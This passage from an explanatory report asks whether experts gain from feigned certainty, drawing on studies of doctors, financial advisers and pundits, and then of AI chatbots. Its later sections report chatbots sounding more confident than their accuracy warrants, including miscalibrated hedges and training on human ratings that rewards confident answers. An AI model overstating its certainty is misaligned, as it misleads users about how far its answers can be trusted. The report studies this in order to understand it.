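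Percentage forecasts can also be hard to check, because clients need dozens of them to judge whether a forecaster is calibrated. An expert can solve this problem by publishing every forecast with its result, but this is profitable only if the expert forecasts well.

Bets can quickly make false certainty unprofitable. Moore and Bazerman recommend contingent contracts, in which payment depends on whether the claim comes true. The psychologist David Halpern won over sceptics of the UK government's Behavioural Insights Team by promising to disband it after two years unless it returned ten times its cost. Suppose an adviser gets $100 for a correct forecast and has to pay $1,000 for a wrong one. An adviser who is right 95% of the time makes an average of $45 per forecast, while one who claims to be right 95% of the time but is right only 60% of the time loses $340. Few patients would want such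 a deal with their doctor, and an adviser's bad year may be bad luck, but an expert who refuses every bet on a confident claim gives the client reason to doubt that confidence.

### Experts with little to lose

L is probably larger for an expert with many loyal clients than for one with none. Hertz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, tested how advisers behave in each position. Their 120 participants acted as advisers competing for a client, who had to guess whether a coin was in a black or a white urn. The advisers saw a grid in which the proportion of black and white squares showed the probability, and told the client how sure they were. An honest adviser would have reported that proportion.

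Advisers greatly overstated their confidence, and they did so more when the client was ignoring them than when the client had chosen them. This may be because an ignored adviser has no client to lose and may win one by sounding surer. *Do we advise as one likes?* (2025) reports that advisers find acceptance rewarding in itself and dislike being disregarded, so the overstatement may also be an emotional response.

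*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of experts deciding whether to make risky recommendations. Experts with a poor reputation sometimes take more risks to stand out, while those with a good one are more cautious. The model predicts that respected advisers will make fewer risky recommendations and be right more often when they do make them, but this remains to be tested. A risky recommendation is also not the same as an exaggerated one, since an expert can recommend something risky and be open about the risk.

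Tetlock's prominent forecasters don't fit this pattern, since they had more reputation to protect yet were more overconfident than less prominent ones. Perhaps even famous pundits risk little because few people track their forecasts, or perhaps the media picked these experts for their overconfidence.

### Exaggerating without a reward

Experts often exaggerate their certainty. Gaertig and Simmons cite research suggesting that advisers do so partly because they expect a benefit, but that expectation may be wrong. Van Zant (2022), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested whether it was in four experiments and a survey of professional advisers. Advisers expressed more overconfidence than people making the same judgements in private, and they kept doing so after clients had punished them for it.

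Van Zant also compared the advisers' public statements with their private beliefs. Advisers deliberately expressed more confidence than they felt when they were reminded that others would judge their competence and when looking competent served their interests. Van Zant concludes that they were promoting themselves, and rules out both self-deception and a sincere wish to help. The advisers presumably wanted a reward, but they exaggerated even when they weren't getting one, so the fact that many experts sound too sure doesn't show that clients reward them for it.

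Other researchers have found different motives. Haran and colleagues (2022) found that advisers alter their stated confidence to be helpful. For example, a doctor might sound surer than she is about an antibiotic because she thinks a hesitant patient won't finish the course. Van der Weele and Schwardmann, in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, found that people who had a chance to profit by persuading others became more confident in themselves, which made them more persuasive.

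These findings can all be true, since different situations can bring out different motives, but they suggest different remedies. Penalties could deter advisers who know that the figure is inflated, though Van Zant's advisers resisted even those. Penalties do little to deter advisers who sincerely believe the figure, because they don't expect to be wrong. Advisers who exaggerate to be helpful might stop if they learned that people are at least as likely to follow a best guess when it comes with an honest range.

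Clients may also react to the exaggeration, as well as to the mistakes. *Do we advise as one likes?* cites research in which people who found that an adviser's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy took it as arrogance and became less willing to accept the advice. This would add to L, but only for clients who have seen enough to compare the adviser's confidence with the results.

### Patient-satisfaction pay

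Some payments reward doctors or hospitals for pleasing patients. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, bases a small part of its hospital payments on scores that include patient surveys. If a hospital ties its doctors' pay to those surveys, the doctors could earn more by avoiding anything patients dislike.

It is unclear whether this encourages false certainty. The Rochester videotapes suggest that admitting doubt lowers satisfaction somewhat, but Cox and colleagues found no detectable drop. On the hospital survey, patients report whether doctors listened carefully and explained things clearly. Patients in the field studies liked these things whether or not the doctor voiced doubt. Doctors would probably raise their score more by explaining the problem well than by hiding uncertainty. But if a doctor has only five minutes, a firm diagnosis is the quickest explanation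 to give.

The survey also can't reward a correct diagnosis that the patient has no way to check. Patients answer it within weeks of leaving hospital, before many wrong diagnoses have come to light, so it rewards first impressions and misses most of the loss that follows once the errors are discovered.

### Professional duties

Regulators can penalize false certainty even when clients would reward it. The General Medical Council requires British doctors to explain uncertainty about a diagnosis, so a doctor who knowingly presents a guess as definite risks regulatory action as well as the patient's goodwill. But the duty applies "if you are uncertain about the diagnosis", so a doctor who is sincerely overconfident hasn't clearly broken it. The interviews with British hospital doctors also showed that the duty hasn't made disclosure routine.

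FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, prohibits exaggerated, unwarranted or promissory claims in communications with the public. A broker who writes "this fund will return 8% next year" breaks this rule even if the fund returns 9%. FINRA also bars brokers from guaranteeing customers against loss.

The risk of a regulator's penalty changes the calculation because it doesn't depend on how often the expert is wrong or how often clients find out. If an expert gains $100 by sounding sure, is wrong 30% of the time and loses $1,000 if caught, and one client in five finds out, the expected loss is $60, so exaggerating is profitable. Adding a 5% chance of a $1,000 fine raises the expected loss to $110, which is more than the expert gains.

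Rules like these work better against guarantees than against inflated probabilities. An auditor can easily spot a written guarantee, but would struggle to prove that an adviser who said "I'm 90% confident" should have said 60%. In the sports experiments, people already preferred percentages to flat predictions, and high percentages appealed to them. The rules are therefore strictest about the exaggeration clients are most likely to see through, and looser about the kind they may reward. An adviser can also avoid leaving evidence by exaggerating in conversation rather than in writing.

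Pundits have no comparable duty. A political commentator needs no licence, so the main penalties for a confident mistake come from viewers and editors.

### Complaints and lawsuits

L is large for the small number of mistakes that lead to complaints or lawsuits. A wrong diagnosis usually isn't enough to win damages, because the patient also has to show that the doctor was at fault and that this caused harm. False certainty could contribute to the harm, because a patient who has heard that a headache is "definitely a migraine" has less reason to come back when it gets worse. Cox and colleagues report that some doctors share their doubts to encourage patients to return and to protect against diagnostic errors.

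Courts have also raised the standard for what doctors must disclose. Cox and colleagues cite the British case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*, which concerned a doctor's duty to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A remaining chance of serious disease can affect whether a patient wants another test or a different treatment, though the case did not create a general duty to discuss every possible diagnosis.

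The threat of a lawsuit may be weaker than the size of the awards suggests. Insurers or employers usually pay the damages, so the doctor mostly suffers stress, lost time and a damaged reputation. Most patients with a wrong diagnosis recover or never learn of it, and many who do learn of it don't complain. Patients who discover that a doctor hid doubts can lose trust, as those with long-undiagnosed illnesses describe, but nobody has measured how many of them complain or sue.

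An investor who loses money has clearer evidence of damage, because the loss appears on an account statement. But the adviser can blame a falling market, and saying "I thought it would go up" does not admit wrongdoing. A written promise is much harder to explain away. Liability therefore gives advisers a strong reason not to guarantee a return, but a weaker one to admit how little they know about next year's prices.

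## How far the findings carry over to AI systems

Many customers of companies that sell AI assistants, like many patients and clients of financial advisers, can't tell whether the answers they get are right. So if human experts earn more by feigning certainty, these companies might earn more from systems that sound surer than they should. But human experts may not earn more this way, since the best evidence that they do comes from a laboratory market in guesses about strangers' weight. People may also react differently to AI systems than to human experts.

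### Three predictions

Most AI systems that give advice are large language models (LLMs), programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that write answers in ordinary language. If people react to them as they do to human experts, then:

- Answers that begin with "I'm not sure" should make people think somewhat less of the system.
- Ranges and probabilities should cost the system little or nothing, and may make people slightly more likely to follow it.
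- Sounding surer should help the system less when users find out whether its answers were right.

The second prediction already has some support, because most of the advisers in Gaertig and Simmons's interval studies were statistical models. But those models only gave a number for each game, while a chatbot writes whole paragraphs and refers to itself as "I".

### An early test with medical questions

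In September 2023, 404 people recruited online answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions for a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI help, and the others saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were adapted from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four were right and four were wrong.

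One group saw the answers with no doubt expressed. For two other groups, a random half of the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The rest of the wording was the same.

| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
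| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt reduced people's desire to use the system by about a third of a standard deviation, but it didn't make them rate the system as less trustworthy. One person who saw first-person doubt called the system "very non-committal". The drop in desire to use the system is close to the penalty that Løhre and colleagues found for unsure restaurant experts. Impersonal doubt did not reduce people's desire to use the system.

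People who were shown impersonal doubt agreed with 85% of the answers that expressed no doubt but only 71% of those that did. The phrase "it's not clear" made them warier of a particular answer without putting them off the product. GPs in the English consultations seemed to protect their authority in a similar way, by talking about uncertainty impersonally. The AI result is encouraging for a company that wants to be honest and keep its customers, but it comes from 94 people who used the system for about 20 minutes.

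The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence about real assistants. The system in Kim and colleagues' study was wrong half the time, so people made fewer mistakes when its expressions of doubt led them to rely on it less. The group without AI was the most accurate. The doubt was added at random, so it didn't help people identify the wrong answers. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, doubt added this way would probably make its users less accurate.

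### Other wordings and displays

Researchers have since tested many other ways for an AI system to express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
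| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is probably due to chance. The gap between "fairly sure" and "not sure" is far too large for that. Speaking in the first person therefore doesn't in itself put people off, since most people still relied on the answer when it contained "fairly sure", which also admits some doubt. We can't tell from the table whether "not sure" did so badly because it is negative or because it conveys much less confidence. The phrase also contained "maybe", which may have contributed.

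Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated help from an LLM. Medium uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better play than high or low uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate. In Codenames, players guess which words a short clue refers to, so a helper that is certain about every guess looks implausible. The result resembles Du and colleagues' finding that investors liked slightly imprecise earnings forecasts best. It comes from a single game, but if it holds more widely, customers would be most satisfied with AI systems that express moderate uncertainty.

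The largest experiment found much smaller effects. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer. This was a right or wrong answer about a physics problem, plant care or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw sources, a high or low confidence rating, or both. The ratings took several forms, including a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) and a sentence in the answer.

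On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. They trusted the chatbot less when it gave its confidence as a percentage than when it used a "high" or "low" label, but this is only weak evidence against the second prediction, because the drop in trust was tiny and both groups saw a confidence rating. Also, a chatbot that is "85% confident" in a fact is rating its own answer, while an adviser who gives the Cubs a 57% chance is forecasting a game.

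Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what such a percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. For users like her, an inflated rating would make an answer more convincing and its mistakes harder to discover.

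Showing uncertainty can even make people follow an AI system more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions and an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was less sure of.

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own final answers. Scores for each step also made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The effect of the shaded words resembles Gaertig and Simmons's finding that adding an interval made people more likely to follow even random advice. People seem to give a system credit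 for showing its uncertainty, whether or not this helps them spot mistakes.

### What pleases users and what helps them

A company that chose its AI system's wording to satisfy users would sometimes choose differently from one that wanted users to be accurate. For example, it might drop first-person expressions of doubt, even though these made Kim and colleagues' participants more accurate. The two goals did not conflict in the Codenames study, where medium uncertainty improved both.

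Expressing doubt helps users most when the answer is likely to be wrong. The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate how accurate LLMs are, and that adding phrases about uncertainty can help them judge accuracy better (UC Irvine, 2025).

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 210 people judged an AI system's replies to instructions for placing puzzle pieces. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the correctness of two kinds of unhedged reply at 78 and 67, and hedged replies at 56. The system had placed only 36% of the pieces correctly on those puzzles, so people probably still overrated it when it hedged, but by less.

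In practice, the hedges in LLMs' answers have often been uninformative. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared how confident models' wording sounded with how often the models were right. On one set of short factual questions, the average gap for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was 48 percentage points. It fell to 34 points when the researchers told the model to hedge when unsure. Newer models may do better, but even if people react well to hedging in an experiment, it won't help them when a product's hedges don't match how likely its answers are to be wrong.

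Tao and colleagues cite Kim's and Xu's studies as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Kim's study doesn't show this, because its expressions of uncertainty were random.

### When users learn that an answer was wrong

The third prediction has the best support. After people had rated the chatbot, Warren and colleagues told them whether its answer was right. This changed trust by nearly two standard deviations, a very large effect, and the type of indicator no longer made a difference.

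Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues argue that a confident mistake is especially damaging, because trust fell further after a confident wrong answer than after an unconfident right one. This comparison is uninformative because people naturally trust a chatbot more when it turns out to be right, so the fair comparison is between confident and unconfident wrong answers.

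The extra fall of about 0.15 points is also no bigger than the boost that high confidence initially gave to perceived accuracy. People may therefore have removed that boost without penalizing the overconfidence any further. If so, a company would lose little by overstating confidence, even when users discover some of the mistakes. Sah and colleagues found a larger penalty for human advisers who were confident and wrong, but those advisers failed five times in a row, while Warren's participants saw one answer.

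In the puzzle experiment, seeing the board lowered people's ratings of the system's correctness to 54, about as much as hedging did. They still thought the system sounded confident (83 out of 100, compared with 86 for the generic replies), but its confident tone evidently mattered less when they could see what it had done.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an LLM over several conversations, and then answered again. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Only some students were told the correct answer after each conversation.

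With feedback, the always-right LLM persuaded students 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the always-wrong LLM persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one. Jones and colleagues did not vary how sure the LLM sounded, so these figures don't measure whether false confidence makes an LLM more persuasive. But they show that people don't learn to distrust a bad assistant just by using it repeatedly.

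### The same doubt from a person and a machine

The best test of whether these findings carry over to AI systems would attribute the same uncertain statement to a human expert and to an AI system, then compare how much trust each loses. There seem to be no such experiments in medicine or finance. Reis and colleagues' 2024 experiments on medical advice come close, but they varied only the supposed source of the advice, not its certainty.

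Other comparisons show that people start with a different level of trust in AI systems, though not always a lower one. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, people most distrusted consultations with only an AI system and least distrusted those with only a human doctor. Distrust was highest in psychiatry. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which 1,502 US adults trusted human nurses more than AI sources, though their trust depended more on how intuitive the advice seemed than on its source.

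In contrast, participants in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment trusted LLM advisers more often than human advisers (83% of the time against 65%). However, the human advisers were other participants with no special expertise, and the questions were puzzles rather than decisions about health. Someone could reasonably trust a computer over a fellow student on a physics question and still prefer a nurse's advice about chest pain.

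The difference in how people initially view chatbots and human advisers doesn't show how much trust a chatbot would lose by admitting doubt. People who expect a computer to know facts may lose more trust when a chatbot says "I'm not sure" than when a doctor does. Or they may ignore it as a standard disclaimer, since most chatbots already carry a warning that they can make mistakes.

Putting uncertainty into words may also matter more when the advice comes from an AI system, because a chatbot's user can't notice a pause or frown the way a doctor's patient can. The psychologist Clara Colombatto, quoted in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, says that people usually convey how confident they are when they give advice, and that AI lacks these cues.

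An experiment could test whether the findings carry over to AI systems by giving participants advice from either a doctor or an AI system, with or without an admission of uncertainty. Detecting a difference between the doctor's and the AI system's penalties for admitting uncertainty would take about four times as many participants as detecting a single penalty of the same size, which may be one reason why nobody seems to have run such an experiment.

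### Similarities and differences

Like patients and investors, people who use AI systems often can't judge the answers they get. Other features of the AI business could make false certainty more or less profitable.

| Feature | Human experts | AI systems | Likely effect on the reward for false certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to judge an answer | Usually poor | Usually poor | None |
| Frequency of use | A few times a year | Up to many times a day | Lower, if users check |
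| Cost of checking | Usually high | Low for some tasks, high for others | Lower for some tasks |
| Penalties for bluffing | Loss of licence, lawsuits, embarrassment | No licence or face to lose, but the company can lose customers | Higher |
| How the manner develops | Training, habit and choice | Training, partly on human ratings | Higher, if raters like confidence |
| Buyer | Usually the client | The user or an employer | Lower, if employers measure results |

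Repeated use could quickly expose an AI assistant's false certainty. If an assistant claims to be 90% sure of each answer but is right only 70% of the time, someone who checks 50 answers will find about 15 mistakes instead of the expected five. An assistant that really was right 90% of the time would make ten or more mistakes in only about one in 40 such sets. Patients would need many years of appointments to learn as much about a doctor. But users have to check the answers and remember the results, and a company may replace the model before they have learned how far to trust it.

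The effort needed to check an answer varies more for AI than for most human experts. A programmer can run code and see within seconds that it fails. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects has no such test, and a reader who hasn't seen the original document can't spot an error in a summary of it. In the break-even condition, the chance of being caught could therefore be close to 1 for one question and close to 0 for the next, even with the same user and assistant.

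People often don't check an AI's answers, even when checking is easy. In Kim and colleagues' study, 93% of people without AI searched the web, compared with 19% of those given AI answers that expressed no doubt. In the group that saw first-person doubt, the search rate was 34% for answers that expressed doubt and 23% for those that didn't. Similarly, Sah and colleagues found that people were less likely to check a human adviser who was confident.

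Records of real conversations show a similar but weaker pattern. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the users' next messages. In about 369,000 of these exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, 29% of the time.

Users asked about answers and disputed them more often when the answers expressed uncertainty, with the balance shifting slightly towards asking. This shift also appeared in conversations about technical help. As with doctors, the uncertain answers may have been to harder questions, and users might have queried them anyway. The researchers also used an LLM to classify the messages, and the records don't show whether users checked the answers elsewhere.

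An AI system's answer can sound well supported without a phrase such as "I am certain". Biswas and Lin found that nearly a third of the answers they studied mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address, so most users had no link to follow. Some of those claims may still have been true.

Penalties for an AI system's errors often fall on the user rather than the company that made it. Biswas and Lin cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented. The court punished the lawyers. A chatbot has no licence to lose and feels no embarrassment, and an error that causes a user serious trouble may cost the company no more than one subscription.

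Journalists can test a chatbot in a way that they can't test a family doctor. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. Customers can learn from published tests like this about errors they would never have discovered themselves, though they may not read the tests or may have no better product to switch to.

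**Training on human ratings** makes approval affect AI systems more directly than it affects human experts. Developers commonly ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. If the raters like confident answers and don't check them, the model will learn to sound confident even if its developers don't intend this. Ulmer and colleagues name training for helpfulness as one source of overconfidence, along with the model's training data and the context of the conversation.

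Experiments that measure only people's opinions are more relevant to how an AI system will behave than to what a human expert earns, because models can be trained on people's ratings. If thousands of raters score hedged answers half a point lower on average, training on those ratings pushes the model to hedge less. But developers can also reward a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy. Tao and colleagues trained an open model to hedge more reliably, so training on ratings doesn't make overconfidence inevitable.

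Business buyers can judge a system by its results. Suppose a company tests two systems on 1,000 invoices whose correct answers it already knows. Each mistake costs $50, and each invoice passed to an employee costs $5. The first system processes every invoice itself and makes 80 mistakes, which cost $4,000. The second passes 150 invoices to employees and makes 20 mistakes, for a total of $1,750. A buyer who runs this test will pay more for the system that flags uncertainty, even if the other sounds more impressive.

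This may matter for a large part of the market. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which about 30% of ChatGPT messages related to paid work. But not every employer runs such a test, and a manager who chooses a system after a short demonstration is in much the same position as a patient choosing a doctor. Some work is also harder to score, as a strategy memo is compared with an invoice.

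### What is known about sales

It is unknown whether AI companies lose customers when their systems admit doubt. None of these studies tests the inference directly by comparing subscriptions, renewals or purchases with how often an assistant hedges or declines to answer.

The closest measure of whether users would come back is Kim and colleagues' question about how much people wanted to use the system. The answers suggest that first-person doubt makes people less willing to use it, but the participants were paid workers rating an invented product, and they had no rival to switch to. Warren and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to use the chatbot or recommend it, but only after telling them whether its answer was right. By then, the type of confidence indicator no longer affected trust. Most users of a real chatbot decide whether to come back without being told whether its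 answers were right.

Biswas and Lin's records show real behaviour, but the researchers could include an answer only if the user replied to it. Their analysis would therefore miss someone who read "I'm not sure", closed the window and cancelled their subscription, which is the behaviour that matters most to sales. It would also miss someone who was satisfied with the answer and left.

Users' stated preferences are not commercial evidence either. In Warren and colagues' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. Yet one of their least common ways of checking answers was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. One interviewee said that after a confident mistake, "I would probably not use AI again." But 81% of the people surveyed had come across inaccurate answers in the previous month and were still using chatbots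 at least monthly. The survey excluded anyone who had given up, so it can't show how many people such mistakes drive away.

The popularity of chatbots that rarely hedge is also weak evidence that people prefer certainty. People may use them because they are fast, cheap and often right, and put up with the false certainty. It is plausible that users would abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know", for the same reasons that Kahneman's prediction about experts is plausible, but both predictions need to be tested.

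AI companies could run that test more easily than a hospital or an advice firm could. They could give randomly chosen users a version that admits doubt when it is likely to be wrong, give everyone else the usual version, and count how many in each group were still paying six months later. They would need to test hedging separately from declining to answer, because a user who reads "it's not clear, but probably yes" still gets an answer. They would also need to report results separately for different tasks, since a programmer who discovers a mistake in seconds may value an honest warning more than someone who never learns that the answer was wrong.
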